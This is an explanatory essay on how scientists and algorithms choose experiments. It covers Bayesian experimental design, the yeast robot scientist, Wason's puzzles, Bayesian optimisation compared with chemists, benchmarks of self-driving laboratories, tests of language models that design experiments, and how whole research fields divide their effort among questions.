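The computed optimum depends on a tiny difference in payoff. At exactly 2, Left and Right look equally good to a second player who ignores the clue, so the theory predicts that she will choose at random. With that one change, the number of matches needed in the simplified calculation above is about 25, twice as many as with the experts' payoff of 6. Balietti and his colleagues ran the game at exactly 2.0 because they thought participants could not distinguish 2.000 from 2.001. But if people can't tell them apart, a theory that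 predicts a complete change of behaviour between the two is unrealistic. Although the 2.0 version worked well in practice, a cautious designer might have preferred 3.33, which gives up some of the calculated gain but avoids this problem.

### When the right explanation is not on the list

The experts' settings produced the most awkward result for the algorithm. Of the original three theories, equilibrium play fitted the data best overall, but fictitious play fitted better at a top payoff of 6.0. A good theory should hold when the stakes change, so the researchers tried a fourth explanation, reinforcement learning, in which players become more likely to repeat whatever has paid off before. It fitted the data better than the other three theories in all five versions of the game.

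If the researchers had run only the experiment the algorithm chose and compared only the original three theories, they would probably have settled on equilibrium play and been wrong. The algorithm chooses experiments to separate theories already on the list, and its score doesn't measure how well an experiment could show that the list is incomplete. The experts' less informative experiment helped show this because it tested the theories under different conditions.

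This is weak evidence for expert intuition, however. The experts didn't choose 6.0 to expose a missing theory, and the 14 participants played only 21 matches over three rounds, so chance may have contributed to the odd result. The researchers present reinforcement learning as an addition prompted by the data, but their December 2017 survey had already listed it as one of four candidate theories. When they repeated the calculation with all four, the best settings stayed the same. Had all four been included from the start, the algorithm's cheap experiment would have pointed to the best-fitting theory by itself.

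The study supports the conclusion that specialists working quickly can choose experiments that are far from the best for separating theories already written down. It also supports spending some of the budget on a different kind of experiment, even after a computer has found the best one for separating those theories, in case all of them are wrong.

### The robot scientist

Human judgement did better in a 2004 comparison. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* describes a machine built by Ross King and his colleagues that chose and ran its own experiments on yeast. Its task was to rediscover which genes produce which enzymes in the pathway that yeast uses to make three amino acids.

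If a gene is missing, the yeast can't carry out one step of the pathway and stops growing. Feeding it a chemical from after the missing step restores growth, but feeding it one from before that step doesn't. Each growth test therefore rules out some of the steps that could be missing.

According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had eight yeast strains, each missing one gene, and nine chemicals that it could add singly or in pairs. This gave 45 possible tests per strain, or 360 in all. To choose one, the program:

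1. listed the hypotheses that still fitted the results for that strain;
2. used a logical model of the pathway to work out whether each hypothesis predicted growth in each available test;
3. estimated how much the rest of the search would cost after each test, averaged over its possible results;
4. ran the test with the lowest expected total cost.

This is a version of halving that takes prices into account. Running every test would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations suggested that five rounds, or ten days, would be enough to solve most of the genes.

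The robot's strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest remaining test, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. Much of the hundredfold saving came from avoiding one expensive chemical. The relative cost of the nine chemicals ran from 10 to 9,375, and the most expensive cost about 15 times as much as the next. It appears in a fifth of the possible tests and accounts for almost 90% of the average cost of a random test. Excluding it and choosing at random from the remaining tests would cut the average cost per test about eightfold, without any reasoning about genes. The threefold saving over the cheapest-first strategy is a better guide to what careful selection added, although the cheapest-first strategy ignored the hypotheses altogether.

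The comparison with people is less precise. The paper calls the robot's strategy "competitive with human performance". Scientific American reported that the robot's results did not differ noticeably from those of graduate students, but that it ran fewer experiments and so cost less. This suggests that trained people were already choosing sensible tests, and that using the formula saved some money but did not improve the answers. The problem also suited people because it had a known pathway, a short list of chemicals and results that were easy to interpret.

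Even a perfect choice of tests could not have identified a single enzyme for every gene. For five of the eight genes, two to four enzymes remained possible because the chemicals needed to distinguish them were not available. A better strategy could have narrowed the candidates this far sooner, but narrowing them further would have required those chemicals.

The robot's successors took on more of the scientific process. King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) reported in *The automation of science* that one of them, Adam, had generated and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes, and that manual experiments had confirmed its conclusions. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) describe Adam in *Automating the Practice of Science* as the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge. But King admitted in Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*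 that spending the same money on human biologists would probably have been more cost-effective. His next robot, Eve, was meant to help search for drugs against tropical diseases such as malaria.

### Why people's questions are better than they look

Psychologists once had a low opinion of how people test ideas. In a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, the experimenter tells participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule and asks them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Many suspect a rule such as "even numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24. The experimenter says yes each time, and they become confident. But the actual rule is any three numbers in increasing order. They would have found their mistake by trying 1, 2, 3, which should not fit the rule under their own theory.

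Klayman and Ha, in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987), argued that this apparent bias towards confirmation is a habit that is usually sensible. They called it a positive test strategy, which means testing cases where the hypothesis predicts the effect. It fails in Wason's puzzle because the true rule is much broader than the one people have in mind, so no positive test can prove them wrong.

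Outside the puzzle, the effects that interest people are often rare, and a test that seems to seek confirmation can then be more likely to refute a theory. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 compounds kill a parasite, and a chemist believes that the effective ones are exactly the 10 with a certain ring structure. In fact, only five of those 10 work, and the other five effective compounds lack the ring. If she tests a compound with the ring, she has a 50% chance of discovering that her theory is wrong. If she tests one without it, the chance is 5 in 990, or about 0.5%.

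Wason's other famous puzzle shows the same thing more formally. Participants see four cards marked E, K, 4 and 7, and must say which ones to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The correct answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Most people choose E, many add the 4, and few pick the 7.

Oaksford and Chater, in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (1994), proposed that people treat the puzzle as they would treat a question about the world, where they can only sample cases. For example, suppose a geneticist thinks it equally likely that a gene variant always causes a symptom and that the two are unrelated. One person in 10 has the variant, and one in five has the symptom. She can examine one more person, and the expected information gain depends on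 whom she picks:

| Person examined | Puzzle equivalent | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Has the variant | E | 0.61 bits |
| Has the symptom | 4 | 0.15 bits |
| Lacks the symptom | 7 | 0.05 bits |
| Lacks the variant | K | 0.01 bits |

People in Wason's experiments tend to choose the cards in this order. A person without the symptom would disprove the rule if they had the variant, but nearly everyone without the symptom also lacks the variant, so examining one of them will rarely reveal a counterexample. When both features are rare, people's usual answer to the logic puzzle is therefore a good choice of experiment, even though it is logically wrong.

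The defence depends on that rarity. If 60% of people had the variant and 70% had the symptom, examining someone without the symptom would yield about 0.40 bits, and examining someone with it only 0.06. Someone who kept to the usual habit would then choose poorly. Oaksford and Chater also assume that people interpret the puzzle as a sampling problem, although the instructions concern only four particular cards.

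We don't know how far this evidence applies to working scientists. *Asking the Right Questions about the Psychology of Human Inquiry* (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2019) reviews the research and lists open challenges, including how people come up with their hypotheses and possible questions. In the laboratory, the psychologist usually supplies both, so people only have to rank a handful of options, and good habits are often enough. But in the economists' game, nobody could have worked out in their head what three theories would predict across hundreds of settings. Human choices are probably close to optimal for small problems and further from optimal as the calculation grows, although no single study has measured people across that whole range.

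### Letting each answer choose the next question

Some researchers already leave these calculations to computers. Imai and Camerer (2016) measured how people value money now against money later using an adaptive design, in which later choices depend on earlier results under rules fixed in advance. This takes fewer questions because each answer can rule out half the remaining possibilities, as in the search for the faulty gene. Someone who would take $60 today in place of $100 in a month would also take $80, so there is no need to ask about $80. Finding the smallest acceptable sum among 32 possibilities takes five questions by halving and 31 with a fixed questionnaire, though the difference is smaller when people contradict themselves.

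Musslick and colleagues list uses of Bayesian experimental design in psychology, neuroscience, physics, biology, chemistry, materials science and engineering. In psychology, it helped researchers discover new models of how people discount the future. So the method can help researchers develop new theories as well as measure the parameters of old ones.

However, the same review reports several simulation studies in which choosing experimental conditions at random worked better than choosing them by theory, and evenly spread samples worked better than adaptive ones for learning a continuous relationship. This can happen when the assumed models are wrong, as in the earlier example of the curved response to a drug.

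### Can language models choose informative experiments?

A general AI system might combine two abilities that these studies keep apart: proposing explanations, as a scientist does, and calculating which experiment would separate them. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ten simulated problems, including finding hidden sources of a signal, modelling how dugongs grow with age and predicting survival after a mastectomy. A language model chooses an experiment, sees the result and chooses again, for up to ten experiments. It then has to predict new results and explain its findings to another model.

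Because the researchers wrote the simulations, they could calculate the expected information gain of every experiment a model chose. They compared this with the highest expected gain among 100 randomly generated experiments and called the shortfall regret. This is a fairly demanding standard, since the best of 100 random designs has a 99.4% chance of being in the top 5% of all designs. However, the random sample can miss the true optimum if excellent designs are very rare.

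All six language models struggled both to choose experiments and to work out the underlying model. GPT-4o had the lowest regret. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Good predictions did not guarantee good experiments, as one model with 32 billion parameters predicted well on some problems but had higher regret.

Background knowledge often did not help either. When the researchers removed the description of the subject and gave the models only anonymous numbers, the models often made better predictions after ten experiments. In some cases, a model that knew the setting made a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded symmetrically around the centre of the map, and kept it despite further results. In a problem about immediate and delayed rewards, GPT-4o's error rose as it collected more data.

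The researchers also gave GPT-4o a statistical tool that let it write and fit an explicit model of the data, then use that model to plan the next experiment. This did not consistently improve results, because GPT-4o tended to write models that were too simple, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

These results are a limited guide to AI today. The AI models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. The researchers also ran only five trials per problem. The regret score uses the true model, which the AI did not know, so a poor score could mean that the AI misunderstood the problem, or that it understood the problem and still picked an uninformative test. The score compares the AI's choices with random designs, so it does not show whether a human scientist would have chosen better.

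Cang's test of two 2026 models, described earlier, comes closer to separating the two failures. GPT-6.1-Sol chose experiments well given its own hypotheses, so the weak point was its list of hypotheses. Balietti and his colleagues had the same problem before they added reinforcement learning.

One response is to divide the work between a language model and Bayesian experimental design. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) does this, representing candidate explanations as short probabilistic programs. Its evaluation covers seven of the BoxingGym problems and includes a control in which a language model receives the same experiments and data but predicts without building an explicit model. Because the experiments are the same, if the full system predicts better than this control, the advantage must come from how it models the data. To measure the benefit of choosing experiments well, a study has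 to keep the modelling fixed and vary who or what picks the experiments.

BoxingGym also ignores what each experiment costs and limits the AI to a fixed menu. An AI can choose the age at which to measure a dugong, for example, but it can't propose measuring something else. Musslick and colleagues say automated design in general has the same limit, because it searches a space of experiments that someone has already defined. Scientists can devise new kinds of experiment that an optimiser restricted to the existing menu could not choose.

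## Choosing the next condition to try

Many experimenters want a better result rather than an explanation. A chemist making a drug ingredient, for example, wants the combination of catalyst, solvent and temperature that yields the most product. Measuring precisely how badly a poor solvent performs would reduce her uncertainty but do little to help her find that combination. So expected information gain is not quite the right score for her, and she needs one that favors experiments that lead to a higher yield.

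The best-known method for such problems is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the most promising next experiment. AI developers also use it to tune the settings of their models. A few researchers in chemistry and materials science have tested it directly against people.

### How Bayesian optimisation picks an experiment

The method repeats a short cycle:

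1. The experimenter lists the conditions she is willing to try and runs a few of them, often picked at random.
2. A computer fits a model to the results. For every untried condition, the model gives a predicted result and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is.
3. A formula turns these two numbers into a score for each untried condition.
4. The experimenter runs the condition with the highest score and adds the result to the data.
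5. She returns to step 2, and stops when the result is good enough or the budget runs out.

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, give the general formulas. With only one earlier result and no measurement noise, they reduce to this:

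predicted yield = *m* + ρ(*y* − *m*)

standard deviation = *s*√(1 − ρ²)

Here *m* is the yield the experimenter expects from a condition she knows nothing about, *s* is the standard deviation around that guess, and *y* is the yield she has measured. The correlation ρ (rho) describes how similar the untried condition is to the measured one, from close to 0 for very different conditions to 1 for identical ones.

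Suppose *m* is 50, *s* is 20, and a reaction at 100 °C yields 75. At 105 °C, with a correlation of 0.8, the model predicts a yield of 70 with a standard deviation of 12. At 150 °C, with a correlation of 0.1, it predicts about 53 with a standard deviation of about 20, almost the same as before the experiment.

The most common score is expected improvement, the average amount by which the next result will beat the best one so far, counting a worse result as zero:

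EI = (μ − *b*)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), where *z* = (μ − *b*)/σ

In this formula, *b* is the best result so far, μ (mu) is the predicted result and σ (sigma) is its standard deviation. Φ(*z*) is the chance that the new condition beats *b*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. For example, suppose the best yield so far is 75 and the chemist is choosing between two untried conditions:

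| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield | 70 | 76 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of beating 75 | 31% | 84% |
| Average gain if it does | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Expected improvement | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Condition A has the higher expected improvement, even though it probably won't beat the record and B probably will. B can only beat the record by a little, whereas a success with A could be large. If A fails, the chemist loses only one experiment, since she can go back to the condition that gave 75. If the standard deviation for A were 5 instead of 10, its expected improvement would fall to about 0.4, below B's, so the chemist would try B instead.

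Expected improvement is a greedy strategy because it scores only the next experiment. It gives the best choice for the last experiment in a budget if the model is right and the measurements contain no noise. For earlier experiments, it leaves out how much the chemist would learn about other conditions. Noise is also a problem because the record of 75 may have been a lucky reading. Savage and del Rio Chanona handle this by averaging the score over many possible sets of true values.

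Chemists also tend to run several reactions at once. One common way to choose a batch is to pick the first reaction, refit the model as if its result had matched the prediction, and then pick the second in the same way. Working in batches means choosing some experiments with less information. If a chemist starts with five results and then runs batches of five, she chooses her seventh experiment using only five results, whereas she would have six if she ran them one at a time.

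### Fifty chemists against the optimiser

The best-known comparison between people and algorithms is a game described in *Bayesian Reaction Optimization as A Tool for Chemical Synthesis* (Shields, Stevens and colleagues, 2021). The researchers studied a palladium-catalysed reaction that makes an intermediate for an experimental drug. In the laboratory, they ran all 1,728 combinations of 12 ligands (molecules that bind to the palladium and change how it behaves), four bases, four solvents, three temperatures and three concentrations. People and algorithms could then "run" any of these reactions on a website and see the real yield.

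Fifty chemists and engineers from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and four American universities played the game. Each could run up to 20 batches of five reactions, about 6% of the total. They could use their own knowledge and what they had seen in the game, but no books or online sources. The optimiser played 50 times with the same batch size, starting each game with five random reactions.

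In the first batch, the chemists' best yield was on average about 15 percentage points higher than the optimiser's. Since the optimiser chose its first batch at random, this gap shows how much the chemists' knowledge helped. By the third batch, or 15 experiments, the optimiser's average had passed theirs, and after the fifth batch its lead was statistically significant. It typically reached the best yield within 50 experiments. All of its runs ended above 99%, while 28 of the 50 players came within 1% of the best yield and 32 came within 5%.

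More than half of the players found a condition that was practically as good as the optimiser's best. A later review of the field states that none of the experts found that best condition, which exaggerates the gap even if it is literally true. The players were less consistent than the optimiser in this game, as eighteen of them finished more than 5% below the best yield and the optimiser never did.

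The top three conditions all used an unconventional ligand, CgMe-PPh. Shields and his co-workers suggest that chemists may have favoured ligands they knew from related reactions, a habit that can affect the choices of a whole field.

Most players stopped before using all 20 batches, often because they believed they had already found the best conditions, and this accounts for some of the gap. Shields and colleagues therefore calculated two extreme versions of the human average. The pessimistic one assumes that players who stopped would never have improved, and the optimiser clearly beats it after the fifth batch. The optimistic one assumes that they would have reached a 100% yield in their next batch, and the optimiser does no better than that. If everyone had kept playing, the average would have fallen somewhere between the two, so the game doesn't show how much of the gap came from poor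 choices and how much from stopping too soon. Players in a free online game also had less reason to continue than a chemist whose product has to go into manufacture.

The optimiser started the game with no results for this reaction, but the researchers had already tuned its settings on six other palladium-catalysed reactions, and they gave it computed properties of each chemical. They describe it as having no knowledge before the game, but the tuning let it benefit from similar problems, although a professional chemist has far more experience to draw on.

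Benjamin Shields, who wrote the software, trained as a synthetic chemist. He said in Princeton University's *Chemistry and computer science join forces to apply artificial intelligence* (2021) that chemists are "pretty good at tackling these problems on their own". The results of the game support his claim for about the first ten experiments.

### The referees' objections

In the published referee reports on *Bayesian Reaction Optimization as A Tool for Chemical Synthesis*, one referee initially recommended rejection. The referee objected that all the reactions used palladium and that the largest search space in the study had fewer than 4,000 conditions, while chemists face millions. The team had also measured every result in advance, which the referee said defeats the purpose of a method for problems too large to measure in full. They added that nobody had shown that yields of 99% and 100%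 really differ, and that the players and the optimiser had started from different reactions.

Shields and his co-workers replied that they needed a fully measured space for a fair test. Only then could they run the optimiser many times, see how its results varied with the starting point, and know what the best yield was. But they accepted that the method also needed a harder trial, and added two reactions of other types, each with seven variables:

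| Reaction | Possible conditions | Yield with existing conditions | Yield after optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitsunobu reaction | 180,000 | 60% | 99% |
| Deoxyfluorination | 312,500 | 36% | 69% |

The optimiser found these conditions after trying about 0.02% of each space, or roughly 40 to 60 experiments. This won the referee over.

The new reactions addressed the objection about size, but no human chemists competed on them. The existing conditions were Bristol-Myers Squibb's usual recipe for the Mitsunobu reaction and the Princeton group's own published recipe for the deoxyfluorination. A general recipe is a starting point for work on a new molecule, and a chemist with 50 experiments would expect to improve on it. The jump from 60% to 99% shows that the recipe was far from the best for that molecule, but not how much a good chemist would have improved on it.

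Both sides of the exchange also show how much of the design humans had done before the algorithm started. Chemists had chosen which ligands, solvents and temperatures to include, and had excluded one class of ligands because of what they knew about the mechanism. In their reply, the researchers conceded that a chemist's bias could leave out something essential. They suggested that the search would then stall at a disappointing yield, which could prompt the chemist to widen the list. However, a chemist who doesn't know the best possible yield may not recognise a stall.

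The reply also reports how well random choice did on the six earlier reactions. With the same number of experiments, random choice ended on average 3 to 9 percentage points below the best yield, and the optimiser ended 0 to 2 points below. Random choice came close because many conditions in some of these sets gave good yields. The gap was wider in the worst cases, where the unluckiest random run for each reaction fell 8 to 17 points short and the unluckiest optimiser run at most 5. These figures slightly overstate how well the optimiser performs, because they come from the reactions the researchers had used to tune it.

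### How many experiments self-driving laboratories save

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Researchers often measure the benefit of the algorithm's choices by an acceleration factor, which is the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a target divided by the number the tested strategy needs. If random choice takes 60 experiments to reach a 90% yield and the algorithm takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6, regardless of how fast the machines work.

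*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 63 benchmarks from 42 studies, covering batteries, catalysts, solar cells, nanoparticles and other materials. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The factor of 100 came from a simulation based on real measurements of thin metal films, in which the algorithm needed 100 steps to match what random choice achieved in 10,000.

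Random choice takes longer to reach a more demanding target. After *n* random experiments, there is an even chance that the best condition tried is in the top 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*) of all conditions. That is the top 7% after 10 experiments, the top 0.7% after 100 and the top 0.07% after 1,000. A target that is ten times as rare takes ten times as many random experiments, so a researcher can often get a larger acceleration factor by setting a higher target.

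In one study of the toughness of 3D structures, an algorithm searched the same space that the researchers had covered with a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times. The acceleration factor was 18 when the target was the best result from the grid, and 56 when it was the best result from the algorithm. Yet the toughest structure the algorithm found was only about 1.2 times as tough as the best one from the grid. Whether the speed-up or the improvement in toughness matters more depends on whether the laboratory is short of time or needs the extra toughness.

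Acceleration factors tended to rise with the number of variables, as expected, because random experiments are less likely to find good conditions in larger spaces. If good results need each variable to be within the right fifth of its range, a random experiment succeeds one time in 5 with one variable and one time in 3,125 with five. An algorithm can use its early results to narrow all five ranges at once. The factors vary widely around this trend, though. With four variables, the reported factors run from 1.4 to 100, and the two results with ten variables are only 8 and 15.

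The advantage over random choice also depends on the size of the budget. Measured by how good the best result is after a given number of experiments, it peaked at around 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrank, because random choice slowly catches up. For five variables, the peak would be at 50 to 100 experiments. The chemists' game had five variables and a limit of 100 experiments, so its budget was about the size at which an optimiser tends to show its largest advantage. (The review describes the game as having ten dimensions, but the rules list five variables.)

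Sharp peaks are harder for any method to find. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the narrower the peak, the more experiments the algorithm needed, and noise made the narrowest peaks much harder still. Cang's test of AI models was an extreme case of this problem.

The reported figures probably overstate the typical benefit. The reviewers examined 111 papers on self-driving laboratories, and only about 40% compared the algorithm with any alternative. People who build these laboratories have more reason to publish favorable comparisons than unfavorable ones, and none of the listed acceleration factors is below 1.

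### The few comparisons with people

An acceleration factor of 6 doesn't mean that an algorithm is six times as efficient as a scientist, because the reference is seldom a scientist. The review lists 33 acceleration factors. Sorting them by what they were measured against gives this:

| Reference strategy | Results | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19 | 2 to 100 | 5 |
| Evenly spread conditions | 6 | 2.5 to 61 | 35 |
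| Another algorithm | 6 | 1.4 to 20 | 6.5 |
| A person | 2 | both 1.3 | 1.3 |

The rows come from different problems, so they can't be used to rank the reference strategies. Only two of the 33 results use a human reference, and those two have the lowest factors on the list.

In one of them, Nakayama and co-workers asked experts to find the best temperature for making a material, using a computer model of the process. The experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed ten, so the algorithm saved about a quarter of the trials. The experts' design efficiency relative to the algorithm was between 0.7 and 0.8. The algorithm needed suitable settings to achieve this saving, and a researcher facing a new problem would not know them in advance. The problem also suited people, because with a single variable they can plot the results and see the curve.

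The other result comes from a three-variable study by Dave and co-workers of how well battery electrolytes conduct ions. The review lists it as "random search vs. human", with a factor of 1.3. The other entries in the list name the tested method first and the reference second, so this one would mean that random choice reached the target faster than the person did. In the same study, Bayesian optimisation was six times as fast as random choice. If both figures refer to the same target, the algorithm needed about an eighth as many experiments as the person, which puts the person's efficiency relative to the algorithm at about 0.13. If the entry is reversed and the person beat random choice, that efficiency rises to about 0.22. Either way, the gap between the person and the algorithm is much larger than for the single temperature.

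These two studies and the chemists' game fit a pattern in which people do nearly as well as the algorithm when there is one variable, or when they have relevant knowledge and only a handful of experiments. They fall behind when they have to combine dozens of results across several variables. But three studies on three different problems are weak evidence for a general rule, and the developers of an optimisation tool ran the largest one.

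A factor measured against random choice is also difficult to convert into one measured against experts. An algorithm with a factor of 6 over random choice is only twice as efficient as a chemist who needs a third as many experiments as random choice, but six times as efficient as one who does no better than random. The game suggests that knowledge gives a large advantage over random choice at the start. The electrolyte study suggests that this advantage can disappear in a space where the person's experience doesn't apply.

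### Combining an expert with an algorithm

Letting the chemists choose the first batch might combine their better start with the optimiser's better finish. Shields and his co-workers tried this by starting the optimiser from each player's first five reactions. These runs began with higher yields than the randomly started ones, but the benefit hardly lasted. The average best yield differed significantly between the two only in the first, eighth and ninth batches.

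Savage and del Rio Chanona describe a similar pattern in work by Kanarik and co-workers on a step in making computer chips. Experts helped the search most early on. Later the algorithm did better alone, and the experts seemed to hold it back, possibly because they changed only one or two variables at a time.

An expert's head start matters more when a laboratory can run fewer experiments. Over 100 experiments, it makes almost no difference to the final yield. A laboratory that can run only five or ten may stop before the optimiser overtakes the expert, and would do worse by replacing a good chemist with an algorithm that starts at random. The referee similarly suggested that the method might be worthwhile only with a large experimental budget.

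In some methods, the expert marks a promising region and the algorithm gives it extra weight. If the expert is wrong, this can mislead the search, so a later version reduces the extra weight as results come in. Both versions ask for the expert's opinion only once, at the beginning, but experts can also contribute after the start.

Savage and del Rio Chanona instead involve the expert at every step. Their algorithm finds the highest-scoring condition and several alternatives that also score well but differ clearly from one another. The expert sees the prediction and uncertainty for each and picks one to run. This assumes that people are better at choosing from a short list than at naming exact values for many variables. The short list also limits the damage from a bad choice, since every option on it is reasonable. In tests with simulated experts, even one who knew nothing about the problem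 did about as well as the standard algorithm.

Another approach uses the expert's ability to compare. A materials scientist may be unable to calculate the energy of a molecule but able to say which of two molecules is more stable. In *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022), Huang, Filstroff and colleagues ask the expert a series of such questions before the first experiment. They choose each question by its expected information gain, the same measure that Lindley proposed for experiments. The answers give the model a rough estimate of how the outcome varies between candidates. Once experimental results arrive, the model weights them and the expert's answers equally, then gives the answers less and less weight.

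With simulated experts who were 80% accurate, this made the search anywhere from no faster to 25 times as fast, depending on the problem. The problems were standard mathematical functions, so the 25-fold speedup may not carry over to a laboratory.

Shields also designed his software so that chemists could add what they know about a reaction. He told Princeton University that there will always be cases where human expertise is valuable. The experiments so far support this mainly for deciding what to include in the search and where to start.

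### Language models that change the protocol

Unlike a standard optimiser, a language model can propose a reagent or step that isn't on the list of conditions, and it has been trained on much of the literature that a chemist would draw on. So in principle, it could provide the knowledge that gives experts a head start and make some of the choices that come before the search.

In December 2025, OpenAI reported a test of this in molecular cloning, the technique biologists use to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 model suggested changes to a standard protocol, human scientists carried them out and gave it the results, and it then proposed the next changes. Over several rounds, cloning efficiency rose 79-fold. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 shows a breakthrough in wet lab biology* explains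 that GPT-5 added two proteins, RecA and gp32, in a combination researchers had not explored for this purpose, and adjusted the reaction's timing and temperature.

An optimiser that could vary only time and temperature would never have found the two proteins. Finding them is the most interesting part of the result, because it widened the search space rather than just speeding up the search. The figure of 79 is weaker evidence about human design, because the baseline was the standard protocol and no team of molecular biologists had the same number of rounds to improve it. A standard protocol is usually a compromise between efficiency, cost, reliability and convenience, so a specialist who cared only about efficiency might also have improved it a great deal. The figure also comes from the model's developer, OpenAI, which worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, and published the result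 in *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*.

A second project connected GPT-5 directly to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. It aimed to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell components instead of in living cells. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a 40% reduction. According to SynBioBeta, the cost of the reaction's ingredients fell from a previously recorded $698 per gram of a standard test protein to $422. A paper from the two companies, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, also reports that the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%.

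Here the human baseline was the best result earlier researchers had published. That is harder to beat than a standard protocol, because those researchers had presumably tried to improve the process. But they had not worked with the same equipment or budget. R&D World reports that the system ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day. At five experiments per working day, the pace assumed in the chemists' game, one person would run about 650 in that time.

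The robots ran so many experiments that it is impossible to tell how much GPT-5's choices contributed. If they had run 36,000 random variations of the best published recipe, they might also have found a cheaper one. To separate the effect of GPT-5's choices from that of the number of experiments, the companies would have to give a team of specialists, a Bayesian optimiser and a random strategy the same robots and the same number of experiments, then compare the costs they achieved.

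The improvement may also be narrow. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes that the companies optimised the recipe for one protein in one system. When they tried it on 12 other proteins, only six appeared in detectable amounts. People also had to oversee the work. The recipe is still useful to laboratories that need that protein, but most need others and may have to repeat part of the search.

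OpenAI has since started testing whether its models can predict the effects of changes to a protocol, as the statistical model does in Bayesian optimisation. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes LabWorkBench, a test that asks a model to link changes in real laboratory protocols to their outcomes. GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. The questions come from private data, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but outsiders can't check the test. OpenAI compared two of its own models, so the results don't show how a working scientist would score.

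## Which questions a whole field chooses to test

A laboratory can choose every experimental condition well and still spend three years on a question that ten other laboratories are working on. In most fields, nobody plans how the field's effort is divided among questions. Each group picks the project that looks best from its own position, and as a result the field can waste many experiments even when no group has chosen badly.

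Suppose a field has two independent approaches to treating a disease. The first has a 60% chance of working and the second a 30% chance, and five laboratories are enough to test either one properly. If ten laboratories all test the first approach, the field has a 60% chance of finding a treatment. If five of them tested the second approach instead, the chance would be 72%. But each laboratory that switched would halve its own chance of success, so none has much reason to be the first to switch.

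### A map of what biomedicine has tested

In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) tried to measure this kind of waste across 30 years of biomedical research. They built a network from millions of papers and patents, in which each point is a molecule and a link joins two molecules that appear in the same document. They modeled an experiment as an attempt to establish a link, and a field's progress as uncovering more of the network.

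To work out how scientists choose experiments, the researchers described each possible experiment by the importance of its molecules and the difficulty of the problem. A molecule's importance is the number of links it already has. A problem's difficulty is the number of steps between its two molecules along existing links. Two molecules that share a partner are two steps apart, while two from unrelated fields may be many more. They then wrote a model of discovery using these properties and used the published record to infer which preferences best explain what scientists reported.

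Biomedical scientists typically chose their questions cautiously, mostly exploring around molecules that were already well known, and this preference grew stronger over the years.

Once the strategy is a set of numerical preferences, researchers can change the numbers and see how the search would have gone. Rzhetsky and his co-workers tried thousands of alternatives on a supercomputer, using a sample of the network. Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* explains that they scored each strategy by the total number of experiments needed to find a given proportion of the links known today. The cautious strategy worked well early in the exploration of the network but poorly once a field had matured. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) reports that the more efficient strategies involved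 taking more risks and looking for more distant connections as time went on, the opposite of what scientists had done.

The paper's abstract calls the best alternatives "much more efficient" in mature networks. No single factor could describe the gap, because it depends on how much of the network a field has already uncovered. A small invented example shows why. Suppose there are 200 possible links among popular molecules, half of them real, and 9,000 among less popular ones, a tenth of them real. Popular pairs are the right place to start, since they take two tests per discovery instead of ten. But after 200 tests there is nothing left to find there. Compare a field that then moves on with one that always spends 90% of its tests on popular pairs:

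| Real links found | Tests needed if the field moves on | Tests needed if it doesn't | Design efficiency of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 109 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 4,200 | 40,000 | about 0.1 |

The same habit is nearly optimal for the first 50 discoveries, but by the time the field has made 500, it wastes about nine tests in ten. A scientist trained early on would have learned the habit while it was still nearly optimal.

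Rzhetsky and his colleagues also found that publishing failed experiments would substantially speed up discovery. In the invented example, suppose laboratories pick at random among the 9,000 less popular pairs, skipping any they know someone has tested. They need about 4,500 tests to find half of the real links if they publish their failures, but about 6,100 if they publish only successes, because they keep retesting pairs that others have ruled out. To find 90% of the real links, they need 8,100 tests with published failures and about 19,400 without. The saving is larger for risky research because more of it fails.

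These simulations are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size. They score a strategy by how many links it finds, but a new fact about a drug that millions of people take is worth more than one about an obscure compound, so some of the attention to popular molecules is sensible. They also count experiments rather than money, and a distant link may cost more to test. Scientists rarely publish failures, so they may take more risks than the published record shows.

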